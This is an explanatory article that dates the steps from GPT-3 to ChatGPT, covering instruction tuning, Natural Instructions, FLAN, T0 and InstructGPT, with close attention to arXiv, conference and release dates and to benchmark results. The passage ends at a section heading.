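# Dating the steps from GPT-3 to ChatGPT: how long instruction tuning took to become a product

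## What instruction tuning is, and which dates a milestone can have

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to do what a written request asks. It comes after a first stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. A model with only that first stage of training is called a base model. Between May 2020 and November 2022, researchers at OpenAI, at Google and in academic groups developed instruction tuning from an idea into the basis of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Dating the steps in between takes some care because one piece of work can have nine different dates, some of them more than a year apart, and people tend to quote whichever is easiest to find.

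### What a base model does with a plain request

A base model continues text. Continuing a question often comes close to answering it, because answers frequently follow questions on web pages. But many other things can follow a request, and nothing in the training favours doing what the request asks. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) gives an example from Google's base model LaMDA-PT. Asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, the model continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

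On a standard English-to-French test, the same model scored 11.2 with no examples and 31.5 after five worked examples (the score measures overlap with human translations), so lack of French was not its main problem. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly traces the problem in GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, to its training, which taught it to predict the next word on the internet rather than to do the task a user has in mind.

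Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and defined two ways to give such a model a task. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only a description of the task in ordinary language. In the few-shot setting, it also gets worked examples, typically 10 to 100. Neither setting changes the model itself, because the examples are in the prompt, the text a user supplies. The examples help because the most likely continuation of a list of English sentences with French translations is another French translation. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

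Users could also phrase a request as text to be completed. Wei and colleagues compare the GPT-3 prompt with their own for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The GPT-3 prompt runs the sentences together and ends with "true, false, or neither? answer:", so it looks like a quiz with the last line missing. Their own prompt asks, as one would ask a person, "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" With natural prompts like this, LaMDA-PT scored near zero on most tasks that required it to write text.

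### Two forms of instruction tuning

In instruction tuning, researchers gather many tasks phrased as instructions, pair each with a good answer, and continue training the base model on the pairs, hoping it will also follow instructions it hasn't seen. Sebastian Ruder writes in his newsletter issue *Instruction Tuning Vol. 1* that it differs from ordinary fine-tuning in its data, which includes instructions as well as inputs and outputs. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same datasets without the instructions, the average score across four unseen types of task fell from 55.2 to 37.3.

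One form of instruction tuning reuses existing datasets. For example, a collection of film reviews marked positive or negative becomes instruction data when somebody writes a template, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", and a program inserts each review into it. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each of 62 datasets. This approach is cheaper because nobody has to write new answers, but it limits the tasks to those researchers had already thought worth testing.

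The other form starts from people's requests and their judgments of the replies. Its central technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid workers write good answers to real requests, and developers fine-tune the base model on them. The workers then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer the workers would prefer. Finally, the developers train the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

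OpenAI found that its labelers preferred the outputs of its RLHF model to those of FLAN and T0, two models trained on rewritten datasets. The comparison used requests from OpenAI's own customers and labelers the company had instructed, so it is weak evidence about which form of instruction tuning is better in general. But it does make it plausible that academic tasks are a poor sample of what customers want.

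The survey *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (2023) defines instruction tuning as supervised training on pairs of instruction and output. Read strictly, this includes the written answers used at the start of RLHF but not the rankings. Some people use the term more broadly to include the rankings as well. The broader sense fits a history that ends in ChatGPT, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT first on conversations written by people and then using their rankings of model-written replies.

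### The milestones

Five models and one dataset mark the route.

- GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, is a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).
- Natural Instructions, from April 2021, is a dataset that joins 61 existing language tasks to the instructions written for their human annotators.
- FLAN, from September 2021, is Google's LaMDA-PT after instruction tuning on rewritten datasets.
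- T0, from October 2021, is a smaller model that Sanh and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tuned in a similar way and released publicly.
- InstructGPT is GPT-3 after RLHF, in customers' hands from January 2021 and the subject of a paper in 2022.
- ChatGPT, from November 2022, is InstructGPT's conversational sibling.

### Nine dates for one piece of work

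| Date | Who records it | Usual precision | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | Often nobody; participants may recall it later | A month at best | How much of the final method existed |
| Training finished | The developer, if it chooses to | A month or vaguer | Whether outsiders could use the model |
| First use | The developer or early users | Often a month | How many people had access |
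| Preprint | arXiv | A second | When the work began |
| Later arXiv versions | arXiv | A second | Which findings the first version held |
| Conference submission | The conference and its submission site | A deadline, to the minute | When the authors finished writing |
| Decision | The conference | A day | When the text became public |
| Conference date | The conference | A span of days | When readers first saw the work |
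| Public release | The developer and the press | A day | How long the model had existed |

The start of a project is its least documented date. The FLAN paper credits Maarten Bosma with conceiving the idea and thanks a colleague for helping to initiate the project, but dates neither event. It also reports that the instruction tuning took around 60 hours on 128 processor cores, but not in which month. When announcing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said that the underlying model series finished training in "early 2022". Sometimes a dependency gives the earliest possible date. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models of its 2022 paper on requests that customers had sent to an earlier version, deployed in January 2021, so it cannot have finished collecting that data before then.

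Records at arXiv, the public archive of papers not yet reviewed, are far more exact. According to its help page *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv stamps each paper with the time when its author clicks "Submit article". The stamp on the first version of Wei and colleagues' paper is 17:55:52 UTC on Friday 3 September 2021. This proves that a text existed by that day, but doesn't show when the work began.

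The submission stamp also doesn't show when the paper became public. Under the schedule in *Availability of submissions*, papers submitted to arXiv between 14:00 on Thursday and 14:00 on Friday, US Eastern time, are released at 20:00 on Sunday. The FLAN paper was submitted four minutes before the Friday cut-off. If the same schedule applied in 2021, the paper became public on the evening of 5 September, though moderation can add further delay. The release time is hard to recover. Hernandez, in *Date of appearance in feed*, asked arXiv to include it in its data feeds, and Erick Peirson, replying for arXiv in September 2019, acknowledged that most of its interfaces lacked it. The submission stamp is therefore the practical choice for dating a preprint, usually with an error of a few days.

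The error can be larger when authors publish elsewhere first. *Training language models to follow instructions* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, is dated 4 March 2022 on arXiv. But the fifth version of the FLAN paper, dated 8 February, already cites a copy on OpenAI's server, so the InstructGPT paper was out at least 24 days before its arXiv date.

Later versions can also cause dating errors. Authors cannot change an announced paper without creating a new version with a new date stamp. *To replace an article* justifies this rule as a guard against back-dating. However, edits made on the day of submission don't change the stamp, and Friday 14:00 to Monday 14:00 counts as one day. Older versions stay public, so readers can compare them.

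The FLAN paper changed between versions. In the first abstract, preserved in a post on Google's developer forum titled *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners (by Google Research)*, FLAN beats GPT-3 on 19 of 25 tasks. The second version, a month later, raised the count to 20, after the researchers reran one test on the same questions used for GPT-3. Version 4, on 2 December 2021, added the appendix containing the example of the dog that runs after the cat.

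Anyone who dates papers in bulk can mistake the date of the latest version for the date of first submission. Beckenbach (2025), in *created timestamp in OAI-PMH*, reported that the "created" field in one arXiv feed gave a June 2025 date for a paper first submitted in 2021. arXiv replied that the feed generally describes the latest version. Using the latest version's date for FLAN would place it more than five months later.

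Conferences add three more dates. FLAN and T0 both went through the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose 2022 timetable set the paper deadline at 00:00 UTC on 6 October 2021, notification of decisions on 24 January 2022 and the meeting on 25 to 29 April. The call for papers gives the same deadline as 5 p.m. Pacific time on 5 October, so a date without a time zone can be off by one day. A deadline shows only the latest moment at which authors could submit. The accepted text may also be newer than the submitted one, because ICLR let authors revise until 22 November, according to its *Area Chair Guide*.

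OpenReview, the website that handled ICLR submissions, stores its own dates, and their labels are easy to misread. Its "publication date" is the day the conference marked a paper as accepted, according to the site's help page *How do I locate the date a submission is made public?* A separate field holds the day the paper became public. Conference organisers can set both fields to any past or future date, and the site's technical reference, *Fields*, recommends the "true" creation and modification dates for finding the real history. Nobody can modify those two, but the creation date does not appear on the ordinary web page.

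A paper can also have two publication years, one for the preprint and one for the conference version. OpenAI's post on InstructGPT cites the FLAN and T0 papers as 2021, the year of their preprints, while *Instruction Tuning Vol. 1* cites both as 2022, the year of the conference. Both dates are correct, but a timeline that mixes preprint and conference dates can put papers in the wrong order.

The evidence for a model's dates comes mostly from the company that made it. First use means the earliest documented day on which people outside the development team could try a model, which may be long before its public release. OpenAI disclosed InstructGPT's January 2021 deployment in a footnote to a post of 27 January 2022, which announced the models as the default on its API, the paid interface through which developers send text to a model and receive its output. Company pages also change after publication,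 without the numbered versions that arXiv keeps. The ChatGPT announcement now opens with a notice, clearly added later, that the product "has evolved substantially since then". An outside record helps in such cases. The History Channel's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) dates the release to 30 November 2022.

In the following sections, a date known only to the month is treated as a range. January 2021, for example, means any day from 1 to 31 January, so an interval measured from it has a shortest and a longest value 30 days apart. Looser phrases such as "early 2022" are left as originally worded, because any exact bounds would be guesses.

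## GPT-3: a paper in May 2020 and an API in June

The measured time from GPT-3 to ChatGPT depends on the starting date, and people have used the word "release" for events more than 17 months apart.

| Event | Date | Days after the first preprint |
|---|---|---|
| First arXiv version of the paper | 28 May 2020 | 0 |
| OpenAI announces the API as a private beta | 11 June 2020 | 14 |
| OpenAI starts admitting applicants to the beta | About 13–19 July 2020 | 46–52 |
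| Last arXiv version | 22 July 2020 | 55 |
| NeurIPS conference | 6–12 December 2020 | 192–198 |
| OpenAI ends the API waitlist | 18 November 2021 | 539 |

### The paper

Brown and colleagues submitted the first version of the GPT-3 paper to arXiv at 17:29 UTC on Thursday 28 May 2020, about half an hour before that day's cut-off. OpenAI's web page for the paper has the same date, so the submission date is a good guide to when people could first read it.

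Three replacements followed, on 1 June, 5 June and 22 July. The roughly 7,000-kilobyte file grew by only 3 kilobytes, which suggests small corrections, though file size is a crude guide. Dating GPT-3 by the latest version would place it almost eight weeks late. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives July 2020 as the month when OpenAI unveiled GPT-3. That date could come from the latest version of the paper or, just as plausibly, from the July wave of beta access.

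Brown and colleagues presented the work in December 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where it won a best paper award. By then the paper had been public for six months and developers were already building on the model, so the conference date is a poor starting point for dating what followed.

### Who could use the model, and when

OpenAI (2020) announced the API as a private beta on 11 June and invited developers to request access. Vanian (2020) reported the same day, in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, that Reddit, Middlebury College, the legal technology company Casetext and the game maker Latitude were already testing the service. VentureBeat listed eight companies that had piloted it before launch, including Quizlet and Replika.

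None of these accounts gives a starting date for the pilots, so the earliest documented date for outside use is 11 June 2020, though the true date is somewhat earlier. The accounts also leave unclear whether every tester had the largest model, because the API ran several from the GPT-3 family.

Most applicants had to wait for access. On 20 July, Tech Brew (2020) reported that OpenAI had distributed GPT-3 in a closed beta the week before. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, from the same month, describes OpenAI admitting selected applicants a few at a time and planning a paid subscription for later in the year. The service was free for its first two months, but OpenAI later described June as the release of its first commercial product.

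The waitlist lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) opened sign-up to developers in supported countries. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) confirms the date. The change gave access to developers without an invitation, but tens of thousands of others were already using the API. In its coverage of the announcement, VentureBeat wrote that GPT-3 had been publicly available since 2020 and that more than 300 apps were using it by March 2021.

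Counting from November 2021 would also date GPT-3 after its own improved versions, because the API already included instruction-following models by then. It would shorten the time from GPT-3 to ChatGPT from about 30 months to about 12. The best starting dates are 28 May 2020 for the research and 11 June 2020 for outside use, which are only two weeks apart.

### When OpenAI trained it

The training dates are much less certain. The paper describes web text from monthly crawls covering 2016 to 2019, so OpenAI cannot have finished assembling the data before 2019. The closest thing to a training date is in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which lists when several models ran. It gives a month for every Google model but only a year, 2020, for GPT-3.

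Together with the preprint, this means that training ended between 1 January and 28 May 2020. A date near the end of that range is unlikely because the researchers still had to test the finished model on dozens of benchmarks and write up the results, which must have taken some weeks. No source gives the exact time, so trimming the range by a month or two would be a guess.

The same study calculates that the training run lasted 14.8 days. OpenAI supplied the total computation, 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and the measured speed of one chip, 24.6 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 10,000 chips would need about 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days. However, the study does not list the number of chips among OpenAI's measurements, and the result depends directly on it. With 5,000 chips the run would have taken about 30 days, and with 2,500 about 59.

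A newspaper account from November 2020, *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)*, says the system spent several months learning from books, Wikipedia and other text. OpenAI may have used fewer chips than the two-week estimate assumes, or the journalist may have counted preparation as well as the final run. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* notes that developers often need many attempts before a final run works. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for the final run on a very large cluster, but it doesn't show how long the whole project took.

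The GPT-3 project probably began between February and October 2019, 7 to 15 months before the preprint appeared. In *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, Brown (2020), the paper's lead author, recalled that the team was working on GPT-3 "as T5 came out". T5 is a Google language model whose largest version ran in September 2019 and whose paper appeared that October. Brown also described GPT-3 as a test of predictions that grew out of its predecessor, GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The recollection is fairly strong evidence because Brown gave the talk in August 2020, less than a year after the T5 paper, and had corresponded with two of T5's developers while working on GPT-3.

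### What a few examples added

In a press statement for NeurIPS, Brown and colleagues said that GPT-3 could do a wide range of tasks when users simply asked in words or gave a few examples. Those two ways of using it often gave very different results. The seven-point difference on TriviaQA is a mild case. The paper's results include much wider gaps:

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
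|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions, % correct) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Removing stray characters inserted between a word's letters (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Romanian to English (overlap with human translations) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |

In translation, a single example nearly doubled the score and further examples added almost nothing, so the model evidently had most of the skill already, as with LaMDA-PT's French. The character-removal scores are harder to interpret because they kept rising with more examples. The model may have been learning part of the task from the prompt, and a model that was better at following requests would not necessarily achieve that part of the gain without examples.

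Across 42 benchmarks, zero-shot and few-shot accuracy both rose with model size, but few-shot accuracy rose faster, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* shows with a chart adapted from the GPT-3 paper. Increasing model size therefore widened the gap between the two rather than closing it.

This made instruction tuning an attractive next step. If the skill was already in the model, modest further training might be enough to bring it out in response to a plain request. The GPT-3 researchers came close to proposing this in their paper. They argued that scaling up text prediction alone would probably run into limits, and suggested learning the training objective from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In August, Brown said that a model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) was poorly suited to other uses, and listed this among several limitations that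 GPT-4 probably wouldn't solve.

The next step can seem more obvious in hindsight than it was. The paper pointed to a general direction and mentioned adding images, but it contained no recipe for training on many tasks phrased as instructions.

### Requests written as unfinished text

Developers in the beta had to work around the problem themselves. OpenAI told them the API would return a completion meant to match the pattern of their prompt, and that they could "program" it with a few examples. In practice, this meant writing a request as an unfinished document for the model to complete.

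Suppose a developer wanted to use GPT-3 to answer customers' questions about a shop. If the developer sent only "Can I return a pair of shoes?", the model might add more questions. The developer would instead write a heading such as "Frequently asked questions", add two or three questions with good answers, then add the customer's question and the label used before each earlier answer. The most likely continuation was then an answer in the same style. The developer also had to specify where the API should stop, or the model could generate the next customer's question too.

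The method worked, but the examples took up space in a prompt of limited length, and the developer had to send them again with every request. Someone also had to find a document format that suited each task. When OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced the API, he told Vanian that its users would need "no machine learning expertise". That was true in that nobody had to train a model, but to get good results, users still needed a sense of how a base model continues text.

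Some of the first demonstrations suited this way of working well. Mckay Wrigley, a developer, spent three hours building an app that simulated conversations with historical figures, according to Tech Brew. A conversation is easy to present as a transcript that breaks off just before the historical figure replies. Another developer, Kevin Lacker, gave GPT-3 a question-and-answer test, and it answered one nonsensical question with "there are three bonks in a quoit". In a list of questions and answers, a confident answer usually follows each question.

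### When John Schulman changed direction

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that base models were hard to prompt because they "basically do autocomplete" (*John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*). After GPT-2, Schulman liked the idea of scaling up models but was not yet convinced that it would change everything. "It was really after GPT-3 that I pivoted what I was working on," Schulman said, adding that the team changed direction too.

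Schulman was recalling this four years later, and admitted in the same interview to forgetting details, such as exactly how many examples had fixed one early fault in ChatGPT and which models customers had been able to fine-tune. It would be unwise to base a precise date on this memory, and Schulman did not offer one. But the claim is about the order of events, which people tend to remember better than dates, especially when their own work changed at the time. It is also not especially flattering, since it implies that GPT-2 had not been enough to persuade Schulman.

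Some outside evidence supports Schulman's account. His statement that ChatGPT's underlying model finished training at the beginning of 2022 matches OpenAI's announcement, though he may have been remembering that announcement. Better evidence is Brockman's December 2020 remark in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020) that GPT-3 and its API were the company's first general-purpose system with immediate commercial value. Brockman was promoting a product, but his remark shows that OpenAI's leaders already saw GPT-3 as a turning point, so Schulman did not invent that view in hindsight.

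"After GPT-3" is still ambiguous. An OpenAI researcher could have seen results as soon as training ended, possibly in early 2020, while an outsider would have counted from 28 May. The earliest plausible date for the team's change of direction is therefore between January and May 2020. The interview doesn't establish a latest date, and the interviewee could easily have remembered a change that took months as a single moment.

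Schulman's account also doesn't show when OpenAI as a whole began product work. The company launched the API two weeks after the preprint, with pilot customers already using it, so other staff must have been building a product before the paper came out. Schulman also credited other people at OpenAI with making base models easier to prompt. The API announcement offered customers the option to improve a model's performance through feedback from users or labelers. OpenAI last updated that page on 18 September 2020, so the offer dates from September at the latest and probably from the June launch.

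## Natural Instructions and other papers that came before FLAN

While OpenAI's first customers were phrasing requests as unfinished documents, several academic groups were working on models that could take instructions directly. *Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie et al., 2020) was probably the first paper to train a language model on written descriptions of tasks and test it on new ones, but its tasks were all questions about a passage. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi et al., 2021), which introduced the Natural Instructions dataset, was the first to use full instructions for several kinds of task. Its preprint came out 138 days before FLAN's.

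Earlier researchers had trained models on many tasks at once, but usually without describing the tasks in ordinary language. T5, for instance, marked each task with a short prefix. Weller and colleagues point out that such prefixes are often little more than arbitrary labels, so a model can't work out what an unfamiliar one means.

### Two papers from autumn 2020

In *The Turking Test*, a preprint posted on 22 October 2020, Efrat and Levy tested whether GPT-2 could follow the kind of instructions that dataset builders write for crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. They didn't train the model on instructions, and it mostly couldn't follow them. When asked for a particular word of a sentence, such as the fourth, GPT-2 got it right 2% of the time. On three real crowdworker jobs, which involved writing questions or sentences about a given text, its success rates were 0.2%, 0.4%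 and 4.2%.

Efrat and Levy refined the instructions by hand to suit the model, and they marked generously, accepting a correct answer even if nonsense followed it. Many of the failures were typical of a base model. For example, in 24% of the sampled outputs for a task about news stories, GPT-2 added to the list of story highlights instead of writing questions about them.

This result is weak evidence about larger models, because GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Efrat and Levy requested access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and were still waiting in October, so the API waitlist delayed research as well as products.

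Weller and colleagues added the missing training step in a November 2020 preprint. They paid crowdworkers to write questions that someone might ask about any US president, dog breed or national park, such as "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" Each question came with about 20 passages, and the model had to answer it for every passage, including those that didn't contain an answer. Each question was a small task description, since the same wording had to work for many passages. The researchers trained the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on 538 questions and tested it on 599 others.

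A question counted as mastered if the model scored at least 90% across its passages, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong answers. T5 mastered 12% of the new questions, compared with a human estimate of 42% based on one author's answers to 55 of them. The threshold somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the average scores were 56 for T5 and 74 for the human.

The larger weakness in the experiment's claim to be first is that the new questions covered the same three topics and called for similar kinds of answer. Still, it had all the parts of instruction tuning, and other researchers soon took it up. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, a January 2021 preprint, used the same dataset.

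### Meta-tuning and CrossFit

Three relevant papers reached arXiv in April 2021. Going by arXiv's numbering, which is sequential within each month, meta-tuning came first, then Natural Instructions, then CrossFit only 62 places later.

In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (2021), Zhong, Lee and colleagues collected 43 datasets for sorting text into categories and described the categories with 441 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the tweet contain irony?" They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on the questions and tested it zero-shot. They counted a task as new only if the training data excluded both the test dataset and similar ones.

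The tuned model beat an existing question-answering model of the same size by an average of 3.3 percentage points on a measure of how well a model separates "yes" cases from "no" cases. Scores rose by more than one point on about 60% of the questions but fell by more than one point on 28%. A model given the same training without any pretraining did no better than chance, which supports the view that this kind of tuning mostly brings out skills a model already has.

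The paper's September 2021 text predicts that larger models would do better and suggests that researchers had underestimated GPT-3 by testing it without such training. It also warns that the method could encourage companies with APIs to collect their users' prompts, as OpenAI was already doing for its own unpublished models. Wei and colleagues cite the preprint under an earlier title, *Meta-tuning language models to answer prompts better*, so a search for the published title can miss early references to it.

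Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CrossFit*, assembled 160 tasks, far more than the other groups. In their main experiment, they trained BART, a small language model, on 120 of them, then trained it again on each new task with 16 examples per category or 32 in all. The first round of training improved results on new tasks by an average of 35% compared with learning each one from scratch, which was evidence that practice on many tasks carries over to others. But the model learned each new task from examples rather than from a description, so CrossFit is not a candidate for the first instruction tuning.

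### Natural Instructions

Mishra and colleagues at Arizona State University, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington noticed that crowdworkers had built many existing datasets using carefully written instructions. They asked the datasets' creators for the original instructions, split them into single steps and put each step in a standard layout. This produced 61 tasks and about 193,000 examples.

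One task in Natural Instructions is to write a question about how long an event lasts. The instructions define the task, give good and bad examples, and warn against questions that the text already answers, such as how long homework took when the sentence says someone spent two hours on it. A good question for "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired" is how long Jack played. Independent annotators followed the instructions on 240 examples, and more than 96% of their answers were correct, so the instructions were clear enough for people.

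For the main test, the researchers held out 12 tasks and trained a version of BART with 140 million parameters on the other 49. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with reference answers.

| Model | What it received | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on other tasks | Input only | 13 |
| BART, trained on other tasks | Input and full instructions | 32 |
| GPT-3, no training by the researchers | Input and full instructions | 24 |
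| BART, trained on the test task itself | Input only | 66 |

Instructions closed a little over a third of the gap between BART without instructions and BART trained directly on the task. BART also did better on new tasks after training on more tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang et al., 2022) later presented a much larger collection of 1,616 tasks.

The score of 13 is a low baseline because a model given only a paragraph has no indication of whether to write a question about it or correct its grammar. The 19-point gain shows that BART used the instructions, but not how much better the tuned model was than untuned BART. The held-out tasks also closely resembled tasks in the training set. For example, BART could be trained to write questions for one dataset and then tested on writing questions for another. Mishra and colleagues also ran stricter tests that left out a whole dataset or a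 whole category of task.

The comparison with GPT-3 is harder to interpret because GPT-3 was about 1,200 times larger than BART but had no training on the related tasks. The revised paper also identifies the model as "davinci-instruct", one of OpenAI's early instruction-following models rather than the base model.

### From preprint to conference

| Event | Date | Days after the first preprint |
|---|---|---|
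| First arXiv version | 18 April 2021 | 0 |
| Second version | 3 September 2021 | 138 |
| Third version | 16 October 2021 | 181 |
| Fourth version | 14 March 2022 | 330 |
| ACL 2022 conference | 22–27 May 2022 | 399–404 |

Mishra and colleagues presented the paper at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, which opened 399 days after the first preprint appeared. The arXiv listing names the conference but not the dates of submission and acceptance, so it is unclear how much of that time peer review took. Ye and colleagues published CrossFit sooner, at the EMNLP conference in November 2021, though the two preprints had appeared at almost the same time.

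The delay put Natural Instructions after FLAN by conference date, though its preprint came out 138 days earlier. FLAN's conference opened on 25 April 2022, and the one for Natural Instructions opened 27 days later. A timeline built from conference dates would make Natural Instructions look like a small follow-up to Google's work.

Mishra and colleagues left at least four other titles in the paper's arXiv files, among them *Learn from Instructions instead of Learning just from Data Samples*. The files also contain an older draft with the same 61 tasks but 620,000 examples. The later version has fewer examples, probably mostly because it capped every task at 6,500, while the older draft applied that cap only to the training data. In the older draft, the researchers trained BART on 26 tasks and tested it on 35, and instructions raised its score from 17 to 28, compared with 13 to 32 in the later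 version.

The draft has no date, but it very probably matches the April version. The file grew by 43% between the first and second versions and barely changed afterwards, which suggests that most of the rewriting happened in September. So April 2021 is a sound date for the finding that instructions help on new tasks, but not for the 19-point gain people now quote.

The second version reached arXiv on the same Friday as the first version of FLAN, about four hours later. FLAN was not yet public, so the revision can't have been a response to the published paper.

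The start of the project is harder to date. Mishra and colleagues wrote that the Turking Test inspired their dataset, so the project would have started no more than 178 days before the preprint. But in the older draft they also thank Nicholas Lourie, a co-author of *Learning from Task Descriptions*, for discussions that inspired the work, which could have happened before October 2020. The researchers estimated that each task took between 6 and 34 hours to prepare. At that rate, 61 tasks would have taken roughly 370 to 2,070 hours, which a few people could have fitted into six months.

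### Who was first

| Work | First preprint | Main model trained | What the training tasks looked like | Help given on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efrat and Levy | 22 October 2020 | None | No training | Instructions, some with an example |
| Weller and colleagues | November 2020 | 11 billion parameters | Questions about passages | A question |
| Zhong and colleagues | April 2021 | 770 million | Yes-or-no questions | A question |
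| Mishra and colleagues | 18 April 2021 | 140 million | Full crowdworker instructions | Instructions, with or without examples |
| Ye and colleagues | April 2021 | 140 million | Inputs and answers from many datasets | Further training on 16 examples per category, or 32 in all |
| Wei and colleagues | 3 September 2021 | 137 billion | Short instructions | An instruction, with or without examples |

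In the final version of their paper, Mishra and colleagues claim to be first and describe FLAN and T0 as concurrent work. Wei and colleagues describe Natural Instructions as a few-shot experiment on a 140-million-parameter model. FLAN's main results are zero-shot, and its model is about 980 times larger.

The zero-shot distinction is weaker than it sounds. In the older draft of Natural Instructions, BART scored 17 with the input alone, 27 with a short prompt and a definition of the task, and 28 with everything, including worked examples, so almost all of the gain came without worked examples. Weller et al. and Zhong et al. had also tested new tasks zero-shot.

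Scale is a more serious difference. Wei and colleagues tested instruction tuning on models of five sizes. It helped the two largest, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at new tasks. A reader of the April papers could reasonably have doubted that a gain in a tiny model would carry over to one the size of GPT-3. The 8-billion figure isn't a general threshold, though, because the small-model papers used different models and baselines. Natural Instructions, for example, reports its gain over a model that received the same training without instructions, while Wei and colleagues compared tuned models with untuned ones.

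Access to models is another reason not to treat scale as part of the idea. Mishra and colleagues could use GPT-3 through the API but couldn't train it, so they used a model they could train. Google applied a similar method to its own 137-billion-parameter model and produced much stronger evidence, but the method was already public.

If scale is left out, the safest date for the idea is 18 April 2021, when Natural Instructions appeared, because nobody disputes that its crowdworker instructions are instructions. The earliest defensible date is November 2020, when *Learning from Task Descriptions* appeared, if a question about a passage counts as an instruction. If the idea includes showing that the method works on a very large model, the first public paper is FLAN, on 3 September 2021. Any idea-to-product time would then start 138 days later than if it were counted from Natural Instructions,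 or 277 to 306 days later than from *Learning from Task Descriptions*. FLAN was only the first publication at that scale, since OpenAI's customers had been using an instruction-following version of GPT-3 since January 2021.

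## FLAN and T0: two preprints six weeks apart, one conference

Wei and colleagues posted Google's FLAN paper on 3 September 2021. Six weeks later, an open research project called BigScience posted its paper on T0, which used almost the same method on a model a twelfth of the size. Both papers appeared at ICLR the following April. These dates don't show when the two teams did the work, but the evidence suggests that their work overlapped for at least part of 2021.

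### How Google trained FLAN

FLAN, short for Finetuned Language Net, began as the base model LaMDA-PT. The researchers sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarization or answering questions about a passage. Most of the ten templates for each dataset described its original task, but up to three reversed it. With a reversed template for film reviews, the model would write a review instead of judging one.

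The clusters were meant to make the tests fair. A model trained on one translation dataset has an advantage on another, so Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test, leaving that whole cluster out of its training data. They also left out clusters that were too similar to the one being tested. For example, when testing whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they also excluded paraphrase detection from its training data. The published FLAN results therefore come from ten models, one for each type of task tested.

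For questions with a fixed set of answers, the researchers listed the allowed answers at the end of the prompt. Without this list, a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and rank "no" higher as a result.

The tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. LaMDA-PT was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many.

| Test | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
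|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French (overlap with human translations) | 11.2 | 25.2 | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| Romanian to English (overlap with human translations) | 9.7 | 19.9 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions, % correct) | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another, % correct) | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Winogrande (which person or thing a sentence refers to, % correct) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 72.3 |

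The effect is clearest in translation into French, where instruction tuning almost completely replaced the examples in the prompt. FLAN with no examples scored slightly higher than LaMDA-PT with five, and adding examples to FLAN's prompt raised its score by only one more point.

The method failed on tests like Winogrande, which asks a model to finish a sentence. A base model already does this, so an instruction adds little. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and coreference. It also failed some very easy requests, such as returning the second word of a sentence, the kind of task GPT-2 had failed a year earlier.

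FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but the two models differed before any tuning. On RTE, FLAN scored about 15 points more than GPT-3 but only 5 more than LaMDA-PT, its own base model, so most of its lead over GPT-3 there came from the base model or the prompts used with it. The comparison with LaMDA-PT is a better measure of what instruction tuning did.

Second, the count uses the template that scored best on a small set of labelled examples, which somebody with a new task may not have. On one inference test, FLAN scored 83.9 with the best template but 64.1 on average, though this is an extreme case because the test has only 56 questions. The averages in the table are a better guide to ordinary use, and they still show large gains over GPT-3 on four of the five tests.

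Wei and colleagues suggest that tuning harmed their smaller models because learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up those models' whole capacity, while larger models had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation. Average scores on new tasks rose as they added more clusters of tasks to the training data, and showed no sign of levelling off by the seventh cluster.

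### What changed between the five versions
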